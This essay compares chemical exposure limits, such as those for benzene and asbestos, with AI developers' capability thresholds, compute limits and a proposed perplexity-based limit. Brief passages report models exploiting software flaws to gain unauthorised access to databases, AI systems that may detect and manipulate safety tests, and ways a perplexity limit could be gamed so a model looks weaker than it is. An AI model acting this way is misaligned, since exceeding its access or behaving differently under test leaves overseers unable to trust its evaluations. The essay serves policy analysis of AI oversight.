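# Setting Dangerous-Capability Thresholds for AI: Lessons from Occupational Exposure Limits

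## What exposure limits and AI capability thresholds are

An occupational exposure limit is a maximum concentration of a substance in workplace air, usually averaged over an eight-hour shift. Expert bodies and governments have issued such limits for solvents, dusts, metals and gases for about eighty years. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an artificial intelligence (AI) model needs stronger safeguards. The companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier developers, began writing these thresholds into their policies in 2023. People who set either one must rely on incomplete evidence, usually before anyone knows how much harm would result from exceeding it. Chemical limits have a much longer record to learn from than AI thresholds do, and that record includes mistakes.

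### Benzene and Astra

Benzene, an industrial solvent and a component of petrol, causes leukaemia. US law limits benzene in the air workers breathe to an average of 1 part per million (ppm) over eight hours and 5 ppm over 15 minutes. The benzene rule in the eCFR, the official online edition of US federal regulations, defines exposure as what a worker would breathe without a respirator, so providing masks does not lower the measured exposure. Inspectors can check an employer's claims by sampling the air. NIOSH's *Benzene*, a reference page from the US government's research institute for occupational safety and health, lists six standard methods for measuring the vapour.

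OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had placed one of its AI models, Astra, at the Critical level for the first time, in cybersecurity. Roughly, that means Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without a person guiding each step. OpenAI based the judgement on benchmark scores and on expert-led tests, in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

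Under the framework, OpenAI was to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, strengthened its protections, and concluded that they were sufficient. It released the model on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), two days after announcing that Astra had met the threshold. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

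A capability threshold therefore works less like an exposure limit than like an action level, a concentration below the limit at which monitoring and other duties begin. An employer can't justify running a plant at 2 ppm of benzene by supplying good masks. OpenAI, however, could sell a model above its Critical threshold once it was satisfied with its own safeguards, and its framework has no higher threshold that would rule out a sale regardless of safeguards.

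Exposure limits and AI capability thresholds both assess a hazard before counting any protection against it, which stops a company from arguing that it has no hazard because it has protection. US law defines a worker's benzene exposure as what it would be without a mask, and Google DeepMind defines its thresholds by the risk that a model may pose "absent mitigation measures". That wording appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

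### Who sets exposure limits

The United States has several exposure limits for benzene. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, sets a permissible exposure limit (PEL) of 1 ppm, which employers must obey. NIOSH recommends 0.1 ppm but cannot enforce it. The ACGIH, a private association of industrial hygienists (specialists who measure and control workplace hazards), proposed 0.02 ppm in 2022, a fiftieth of the legal limit, as Fontaine (2022) reported in the trade press. OSHA's *Permissible Exposure Limits*, an annotated table, lists the agency's limits beside those of NIOSH and California's regulator, and refers readers to the ACGIH's.

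The ACGIH calls its exposure limits Threshold Limit Values (TLVs). *But They Are Not Thresholds* (Roach and Rappaport, 1990) quotes the definition of a TLV as conditions under which "nearly all workers may be repeatedly exposed day after day without adverse effect". An ACGIH committee chooses the values and publishes its reasons in a separate volume, which covered 600 chemicals by 1986. In 1988 the committee's chairman described TLVs as health-based recommendations. Roach and Rappaport reviewed the underlying studies of workers and volunteers and concluded that many of the values reflected what industry could already achieve.

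The ACGIH intended TLVs as unofficial guides. Congress changed their status with the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which created OSHA and NIOSH. Writing limits one substance at a time would have taken OSHA years, so section 6(a) of the Act gave it a one-time power to adopt existing federal standards and national consensus standards unchanged. The Labor Department had already imposed the ACGIH's 1968 list on government contractors, which made the list a federal standard. OSHA adopted essentially all of it, and the limits became law without anyone having to justify them again.

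OSHA's first benzene limit came from a different source, a 1969 consensus standard that allowed an average of 10 ppm, a ceiling of 25 ppm and ten-minute peaks of 50 ppm. OSHA later replaced it in most workplaces with a benzene-specific rule, and did the same for only a small number of other substances. In 1989 it adopted the ACGIH's entire 1987–88 list, but a federal appeals court threw out the new limits in 1992, and most of the legal limits still date from the first adoption. In *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), OSHA asked the public how it might do better.

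Other countries also based their lists on TLVs, including West Germany, Britain, Japan and Sweden, according to Roach and Rappaport. Two national lists may therefore give the same number because they share a common source, rather than because two groups of toxicologists reached it separately. Germany's values come from the MAK commission, a panel of scientists under the German Research Foundation (MAK abbreviates the German for maximum workplace concentration). In the European Union, a scientific committee gives advice, and EU directives then set the values. SCOEL was that committee for many years, and the Committee for Risk Assessment at the European Chemicals Agency has had the role since 2019.

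### Safety frameworks and the laws that require them

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and managing severe risks from its models. METR introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September that year. The policy covered only catastrophic risks, such as an AI model directly causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, where the harm would not have happened without the model.

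Anthropic (2026) retrospectively described the principle as an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model exceeds a certain ability, the company must adopt stricter safeguards. Anthropic specified the earlier sets of safeguards in detail but left the later ones, for models several generations away, largely undefined. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. Companies still borrow from one another. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that its criteria draw on Meta's and that its reports parallel Anthropic's. Similarity between frameworks is therefore weak evidence that they are right, as it is for national lists of chemicals.

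Governments took up the idea at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised to publish a framework and set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Four more have joined since. The commitments, quoted in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), let each company choose whether to base its thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or something else. Even with that freedom, some signatories were slow to deliver. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six that had published no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

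By December 2025 METR had twelve published frameworks to compare, and counted how many contained each of nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks with it (of 12) | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights (the files that make up a trained model) | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards at deployment | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
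| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation in testing | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of testing | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 12 | none |
| Provision for updates | 12 | none |

Elicitation, the least common element, is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full capabilities. If a developer neglects it, a model can cross a threshold without the developer noticing. The threats that thresholds most often address are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

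METR counted whether each policy has an element, so a weak clause counts as much as a strong one. The count also doesn't distinguish Microsoft's thresholds, which are qualitative by design, from those of xAI and Magic, which rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. It is also out of date, because it covers a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry ought to do, and Anthropic will not commit to the more demanding industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

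Frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Anthropic says New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, identifies a similar scheme in Illinois. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU AI Act, is more specific about form. Developers who sign it must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework to show how its practices meet the Californian and European rules.

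Neither California nor the EU sets the capability thresholds itself. SB 53 holds developers to thresholds they wrote themselves, whereas Congress in 1970 let OSHA take exposure limits from outside bodies and impose them on every employer. A chemical law like SB 53 would have had each company choose a benzene limit, publish it and keep to it. Singer and colleagues defend this approach, arguing that the companies hold much of the expertise and that forced disclosure will produce the evidence needed for better rules. That is a reasonable case for a first law, although for now it leaves developers to set the thresholds that restrict their own products.

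Federal law may change this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress in early December 2026, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies hope to launch a standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. It would be private, like the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), but government hygienists founded the ACGIH, whereas the founders of this body would be the companies that its standards are meant to restrain.

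### Ability, risk and deep uncertainty

A capability threshold describes something a model can do, whereas a risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues give examples of risk thresholds from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

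Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI developers use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, then base decisions on the capability thresholds. A developer would first specify how much added risk is too much. It would then identify how a model's capabilities could lead to harm, and set its capability thresholds at the point where the risk becomes excessive. They advise against basing decisions directly on risk thresholds because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable.

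An exposure limit also uses something measurable to control a risk that can't be measured directly. An inspector can't measure a worker's risk of leukaemia on a given afternoon, but can measure the benzene in the air. An exposure-response relation, which describes how the risk of harm changes with exposure, connects that reading to the disease. In AI, a model's ability corresponds to the benzene concentration, but nobody yet has an equivalent relation between ability and the risk of harm.

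This predicament is called deep uncertainty, which means that experts cannot agree on how to model a problem or on the probabilities involved. AI developers often don't know which variables to plot against each other, whereas toxicologists do, even though they may dispute what benzene does at 0.1 ppm. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived before the trial ended.

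A numerical threshold can be just as hard to interpret. One of Anthropic's is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, where the automation of research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in an unredacted company report. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July 2026, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The cause also matters, and Anthropic was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 was not due to AI. On 10 November, the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In a document about its newest model, dated one day earlier, it had taken the view that this model did not meet the threshold.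 Both statements can be true, but an outsider trying to tell whether Anthropic has met the threshold has to trust the company's forecast.

Singer and colleagues say governments face an evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave society open to serious harm.

### The steps in setting a limit

Whatever the hazard, the people who set a limit face roughly the same decisions.

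1. They choose a unit, such as parts per million over eight hours, or a description of what a model could help someone do.
2. They gather evidence that ties the unit to harm.
3. They decide on a safety margin, the distance between what they permit and the level they believe to be dangerous. In toxicology they often get it by dividing an observed effect level by an assessment factor, a number that allows for what nobody knows.
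4. They need a test that shows whether a workplace or a model has crossed the line.
5. They settle how much risk may remain, and who has to prove that a given level is safe or unsafe.
6. They ask what industry can achieve, and at what cost.
7. They revise the limit, or fail to, as knowledge and the hazard change.

The industry in question usually holds much of the data and pays many of the experts. Its influence on the committee therefore affects every item in the list, as do the rules that keep the committee independent and its reasoning open.

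Koessler and colleagues looked to safety-critical industries for guidance on AI, and their introduction cites regulators of nuclear power, shipping, aviation and space flight. Workplace air is not among these examples but should be, because an exposure limit, like a capability threshold, specifies something measurable as a proxy for a probability, whereas an aviation rule specifies the probability directly.

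### Where the two fields differ

The same chemical harm occurs in many workers. A US survey from 1981–83 estimated that about 272,300 workers were potentially exposed to benzene, and Fontaine suggests that the figure may now be closer to 1.37 million. With populations that large, epidemiologists can count the sick and discover, though often decades late, that a limit was too high. AI frameworks address rare, catastrophic harms. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It would be unacceptable to wait for a series of such events to learn from, and a few years without one provide little evidence about whether a threshold is in the right place.

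Cybersecurity is a partial exception. Singer and colleagues note that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases, and they expect such incidents to become more frequent. Investigators could count these incidents, much as factory doctors counted cases of poisoning, though small incidents may not predict large ones.

People who want to misuse an AI model try to get past its safeguards and change their methods when one fails, whereas nobody tries to get benzene past a ventilation system. In its policy, Anthropic expects its protections against chemical and biological misuse to hold but gives no guarantee, citing "continually adaptive attackers". It also acknowledges there that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. A properly taken air sample is good evidence of exposure on the day it was taken, but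 anyone interpreting a safety test has to allow for the possibility that the model behaved differently because it was being tested.

AI models also change within months. Benzene is the same molecule it was in 1945, so a sound study from any decade since still counts as evidence about it. Roach and Rappaport note that its recommended limit that year was 100 ppm. A study of one AI model only partly applies to its successor. The thresholds change nearly as fast as the models. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy from September 2023 to May 2026, and a ninth took effect that July. The eighth revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, three months after the company rewrote the whole policy.

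## What the limit is stated in

The people setting a limit have to choose what it measures before they can debate the number. Inspectors can enforce only what the limit measures, and lowering the number does little good if that measure misses the hazard.

### Averages, short-term limits and ceilings

Limits for gases and vapours are usually stated in parts per million, and limits for dusts in milligrams per cubic metre of air. Both also specify a period of time. To calculate an eight-hour average, a hygienist multiplies each concentration by the hours the worker spent in it, adds up the results and divides by eight. Someone who breathes 8 ppm of benzene for one hour and clean air for the other seven has an average exposure of 1 ppm, which is exactly the US eight-hour limit.

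An average makes sense where harm builds up with the total dose over years, as toxicologists generally assume for benzene and leukaemia. It gives little protection against a substance that injures people within minutes. Chlorine burns the airways at once, so OSHA gives it a ceiling of 1 ppm, which a worker's exposure may never exceed. An eight-hour average of 1 ppm would allow 32 ppm for a quarter of an hour, about three times the level that NIOSH considers immediately dangerous to life or health. The short-term limit falls between the average and the ceiling, and is usually an average over 15 minutes. Benzene's is 5 ppm, so the worker who spent an hour at 8 ppm would have broken it despite meeting the daily average.

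### Asbestos: counting the wrong particles

In 1938 Dreessen and colleagues at the US Public Health Service surveyed asbestos textile mills in North Carolina and suggested keeping the dust below 5 million particles per cubic foot of air. The ACGIH adopted that figure in 1946. To check compliance, a technician bubbled air through a flask of liquid to trap the dust, then counted the particles under a microscope. Asbestos fibres, grains of other minerals and scraps of cotton all counted equally.

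Asbestos harms people mainly through long, thin fibres that lodge deep in the lung, and the share of these fibres in the dust varies from room to room. The epidemiologist John Dement and colleagues later reconstructed past exposures at a South Carolina textile plant, using samples taken by both the old method and a newer one that counts only fibres. For each million particles per cubic foot, they assumed 3 fibres per cubic centimetre in most of the plant but 8 where workers prepared the raw asbestos. The old limit would have allowed about 15 fibres per cubic centimetre in most of the plant, then, and about 40 in the preparation area. An employer could also have met the limit by removing harmless dust and leaving the fibres in the air.

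During the 1960s hygienists moved to the newer method, drawing air through a membrane filter and counting only fibres longer than 5 micrometres and at least three times as long as they were wide. The British Occupational Hygiene Society proposed a limit of 2 fibres per cubic centimetre in 1968. OSHA's 1972 standard allowed 5, reduced to 2 in 1976, and its limit today is 0.1. The fibre count is still a proxy, since an ordinary light microscope misses the thinnest fibres and the 5-micrometre cut-off is based in large part on what technicians can count reliably. But it tracks the part of the dust that causes disease, so regulators who lowered the limit after 1972 could expect the hazard to fall too.

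### Training compute

In AI, the closest equivalent to a particle count is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 and includes any later fine-tuning in the total. These thresholds determine which models and companies have legal duties, leaving other tests to determine what is dangerous. Compute is useful for assigning legal duties because a developer can estimate it before training begins and an auditor can check it without running the model.

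Compute tracks ability only while training methods stay the same. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers were largely relying on the assumption that larger pretraining runs produce more capable models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. Caputo pointed out that companies were already getting better results in other ways, such as letting a model reason at length before it answers.

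In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The total includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, and many of the models used considerably less. Under SB 53, a model below the 10^26 threshold isn't a "frontier model", however capable it is. Anthropic would still have duties under the law if it had trained even one model above the threshold, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the post, noted that Kaplan's wording doesn't rule out that the company's largest models exceeded it. The EU's lower threshold covers more models, and the European Commission can also designate a model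 below it.

The disclosure matters even more for proposed international agreements that would monitor large computing clusters and leave small ones alone. backslashN worried that unmonitored clusters might already be big enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need, and guessed that methods new in 2026 had cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third. If that guess is roughly right, a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations allows more capable models every year with no change in the law.

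A limit stated in compute can cover more than a single training run. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose restricting the compute that a company spends on all work that improves AI capabilities. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to escape it, so they would rather include some harmless work than miss some that speeds up progress. They prefer this definition to the simplest one, which would treat everything an AI company does as capabilities work, because theirs lets companies spend the rest of their compute on safety research and on serving outside users. However, these exemptions give adjudicators more to argue about.

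### Scores, descriptions, uplift and harm

A benchmark score measures ability more directly than compute does. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, set a simple threshold of this kind in 2024. It would begin a full programme of tests for dangerous capabilities once a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the measurement. But a programming score is weak evidence of whether a model can help someone make weapons, and developers can raise the score by training on similar problems. Models also improve until they score near the maximum on a benchmark, after which it no longer separates dangerous models from merely good ones. Anthropic doesn't name a test or a passing score in its current policy, saying it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a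 threshold.

Most developers describe an ability in words instead. OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, the one Astra reached, concerns attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". Such a description is close to what people fear, and a new benchmark doesn't make it obsolete. But no instrument measures how hardened a system is, and two honest testers could disagree about how many systems count as "many".

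A limit can also be stated in uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with working without it. Anthropic has two thresholds of this kind for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it. The higher one concerns novel weapons with potential consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

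Anthropic defines "otherwise" in a footnote as a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, a developer could compare each model with the one before it and find only a small improvement every time, however large the total became. Uplift is also expensive to measure because testers need people to attempt the task with and without the model. Newer models may come out before the results are ready, as Anthropic found with its long laboratory trial.

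A threshold can also refer directly to harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Harm is what the public cares about, but nobody can observe it when a developer has to decide whether to release a model. For cybercrime, even the baseline is uncertain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate of $500 billion in damage a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Harm also depends on who has access to the model, so a developer could get below such a threshold by restricting access without changing the model.

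### Three companies and one hazard

Anterola and colleagues compare the cybersecurity thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The table adds Anthropic's latest version, from July 2026.

| Company and level | What a model must do to reach it | Unit | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (February and July 2026) | No threshold | None | Nothing |
| Google DeepMind, single level (September 2025) | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Uplift and outcome | A world "without generative AI" |
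| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Described ability | Nothing |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and build working attacks on them unaided, or devise and carry out new attack strategies when given only a broad goal | Described ability | Nothing |

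In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic listed cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but wrote that neither the threshold nor the safeguards were clear yet. It dropped the category in February 2026 without settling either. The four thresholds in its July version cover two kinds of weapon, misaligned AI systems and automated research. The company still tests its models' hacking skills, but no test result would require it to strengthen its safeguards under the policy.

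Anterola and colleagues think Google's threshold and OpenAI's High level describe roughly the same harm, so the two companies could agree on a common minimum there. They don't expect this at OpenAI's Critical level, because neither of the other companies has an equivalent. Google's threshold and OpenAI's High level still require different evidence. A model that can automate an attack meets OpenAI's High level as soon as a tester demonstrates that ability, but it reaches Google's threshold only if someone also concludes that attackers would use it to cause severe harm they could not otherwise have caused. A developer that publishes an outcome threshold like Google's can therefore agree with every test result and still dispute that its model has crossed the threshold.

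To get around this, Anterola and colleagues translate the thresholds into expected harm, though they had to assume many of the inputs. They give an illustrative figure for cyberattacks but found too little evidence to support any number for biological weapons.

### "Double the rate of progress"

For automated AI research, Anthropic measures how fast AI as a whole is improving. The concern is that AI systems that do AI researchers' work could speed up progress until every other danger arrives faster than people can prepare for it. A developer reaches Anthropic's threshold if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress shows a "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic defines as double the rate of progress.

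The threshold is double the normal rate of progress, which means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, a developer trains with 3 times as much compute and becomes 3 times as efficient at using it, which together have the same effect as a 9-fold increase in compute. Because such gains multiply from year to year, the threshold is a 9 × 9, or 81-fold, increase in a year. Doubling the 9-fold increase to 18-fold would give only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

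Automated research can improve algorithms much faster than it can build chip factories. If compute still grew 3-fold in the year, algorithmic efficiency would have to rise 27-fold for the combined gain to reach 81-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Anthropic warns in the same footnote that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

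Anthropic introduced this version of the policy in February 2026 and reworded the research threshold twice within five months, in version 3.1 in April and version 3.4 in July. Rewording was needed to rule out misreadings. A reader who took "double" to refer to productivity would expect the threshold to be reached much too early, and the footnote with the 9-fold and 81-fold figures prevents that. The threshold also depends on the baseline. In March 2025 the company used the average pace from 2018 to 2024, which it put at about 35-fold a year, so doubling meant roughly a 1,000-fold increase. The 9-fold figure is only an example, but it shows that a different baseline can change the threshold greatly even if the wording still says "double".

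Any baseline from the early 2020s has a further problem, because the pace of AI progress nearly doubled well before AI systems were doing much of the research. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast over the most recent two years as over the two before them. The change came around April 2024 and coincided with the first reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. To deal with this, Anthropic's current text requires double the fastest pace the company has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI, as well as double the pace it would otherwise expect.

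Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, so that Anthropic does not trigger the threshold merely by hiring more staff or buying more chips. But this condition requires a judgement about causes as well as a measurement, and outsiders have trouble checking that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

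Anthropic's threshold applies to "aggregate capabilities", a phrase it doesn't tie to any one index. METR's figure was 1.97, and the choice of index and baseline could easily have put it above or below 2. Anterola and colleagues propose that every company agree on a measure of progress, establish its baseline trend, then check whether a new model breaks the trend. They believe this procedure would cover the wording of all three companies. The companies still use different numbers, with Anthropic's threshold at twice the normal speed and OpenAI's at five times. OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement includes a generational advance, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

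### A common limit based on perplexity

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* had already called on frontier labs to agree on shared safety principles. In November 2026 the company's chief scientist, Pachocki, suggested a unit for them. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that developers should therefore compare models by how well they predict.

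Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Raschka (2026) explains it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a long text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. The average is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and a lower figure means better prediction. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity would be 0.69.

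Pachocki predicted "further transformative capabilities" as models enter the range from 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He also expected the usual methods of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable. He proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for crossing them was a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

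Perplexity falls when a developer finds a more efficient way to train, so a limit on perplexity would capture progress that a limit on compute would miss. The data Pachocki published with the proposal cover 13 OpenAI models, measured on code from the company's codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. By this measure, OpenAI's pretraining progressed about seven times as fast after February 2026 as before.

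Davidmanheim objected to setting the limit per token because Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose the individual logarithms for a passage add up to 70. A model that divides the passage into 100 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.70, while one that divides it into 130 has 0.54, although the two predict the passage equally well. Measuring per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look much closer to the limit than they are. Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam soon replied that OpenAI had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenization was easy. They are right about the adjustment, since testers can divide by the number of characters instead. Davidmanheim answered that a company seeking a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs correcting.

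For a common unit to work, companies would also need to measure loss on the same text. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own data and their own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is relaxed about this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary on Don't Worry About the Vase, because he thinks the path from one model to the next within the same family is what matters at first. That is enough for tracking progress, but hardly enough for a limit that several companies promise to obey.

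Gaming is harder to fix. Developers want high scores on most tests, but under a perplexity limit a developer would want its model to look worse than it is. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thought it would be easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agreed that a developer could do this trivially by sabotaging predictions on a known text, but thought most other measures were even easier to game. Kaplan similarly objected that a company could change its training to worsen the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost, the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). Perplexity can also mislead without any cheating. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that perplexity doesn't always favour the more accurate of two models, because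 the score also depends on a model's confidence.

Kaplan's main objection was that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. But o3 scored higher on Anthropic's internal composite measure of overall ability, with 149 to GPT-4.5's 137. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that, in OpenAI's data, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although the company released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Loss has the same flaw as the particle count, because two models with the same loss can present very different hazards.

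A limit on pretraining might make matters worse. Kaplan expected companies to shift their effort into reinforcement learning, where he thought models were more likely to learn unintended goals. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the company has evidence linking flawed environments to some recent incidents. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, another problem that Lorica (2026) takes from Kaplan's reply in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Stein-Perlman went further, concluding that limits should apply to AI research itself, through caps on compute or delays before deployment.

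Kaplan did not reject a shared limit, but he wanted developers to track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic had proposed, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, publishing how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Pachocki's wording, "perplexity and other measurements", allows for all of these, so the two companies disagree less about the principle than about how far a limit can rely on loss.

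Neither company has shown which dangerous abilities appear at which reading. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said that nobody had predicted where on OpenAI's scale each capability would appear. Pachocki wrote that he did not know what new capabilities would appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and that developers might not be testing for them.

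## The evidence behind the number

Anyone who proposes a limit, whether on perplexity or on benzene, has to find out what happens at that level. For workplace air, people have tried to do this since the 1880s, when Max Gruber, a hygienist in Munich, kept twelve rabbits and two hens in air containing measured amounts of carbon monoxide for up to 47 hours over three days. He concluded that the gas probably begins to do harm at 500 ppm and certainly does none below 200 ppm. He also breathed it himself at 210 and 240 ppm, for three hours on each of two days, and felt nothing. *The History and Biological Basis of Occupational Exposure Limits for Chemical Agents* (Paustenbach, Cowan and Sahmel, 2011) describes these experiments and adds that an American standards committee chose a limit of 100 ppm in 1941. OSHA's limit today is 50 ppm.

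### Workers, volunteers, animals and analogy

Committees have used the same few kinds of evidence ever since. Paustenbach and colleagues report the main basis for 414 of the ACGIH's limits up to 1968. The ACGIH's list from that year later became US law.

| Main evidence | Limits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with workers in industry | 157 | 38% |
| Experiments on volunteers | 45 | 11% |
| Experiments on animals | 111 | 27% |
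| Analogy with another chemical | 101 | 24% |

Studies of workers provide the most direct evidence for setting a limit, because they cover people who breathed the substance at work, often for years. In the South African gold mines, doctors X-rayed miners' chests at intervals and others measured the dust, and in 1916 the authorities compared the two sets of results to set a limit. But researchers can't choose what workers breathe, and they often have to guess what the air was like decades earlier.

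With volunteers, researchers can set the concentration exactly. This works for irritation, which people notice within minutes, but not for cancer, because volunteers can't spend twenty years in a test chamber. Animals can breathe a substance for their whole lives, but someone then has to extrapolate the results from rats to people, usually with assessment factors. Analogy requires no observations of the substance itself. The committee reasons from what it knows about a similar chemical, as it did for almost a quarter of the limits.

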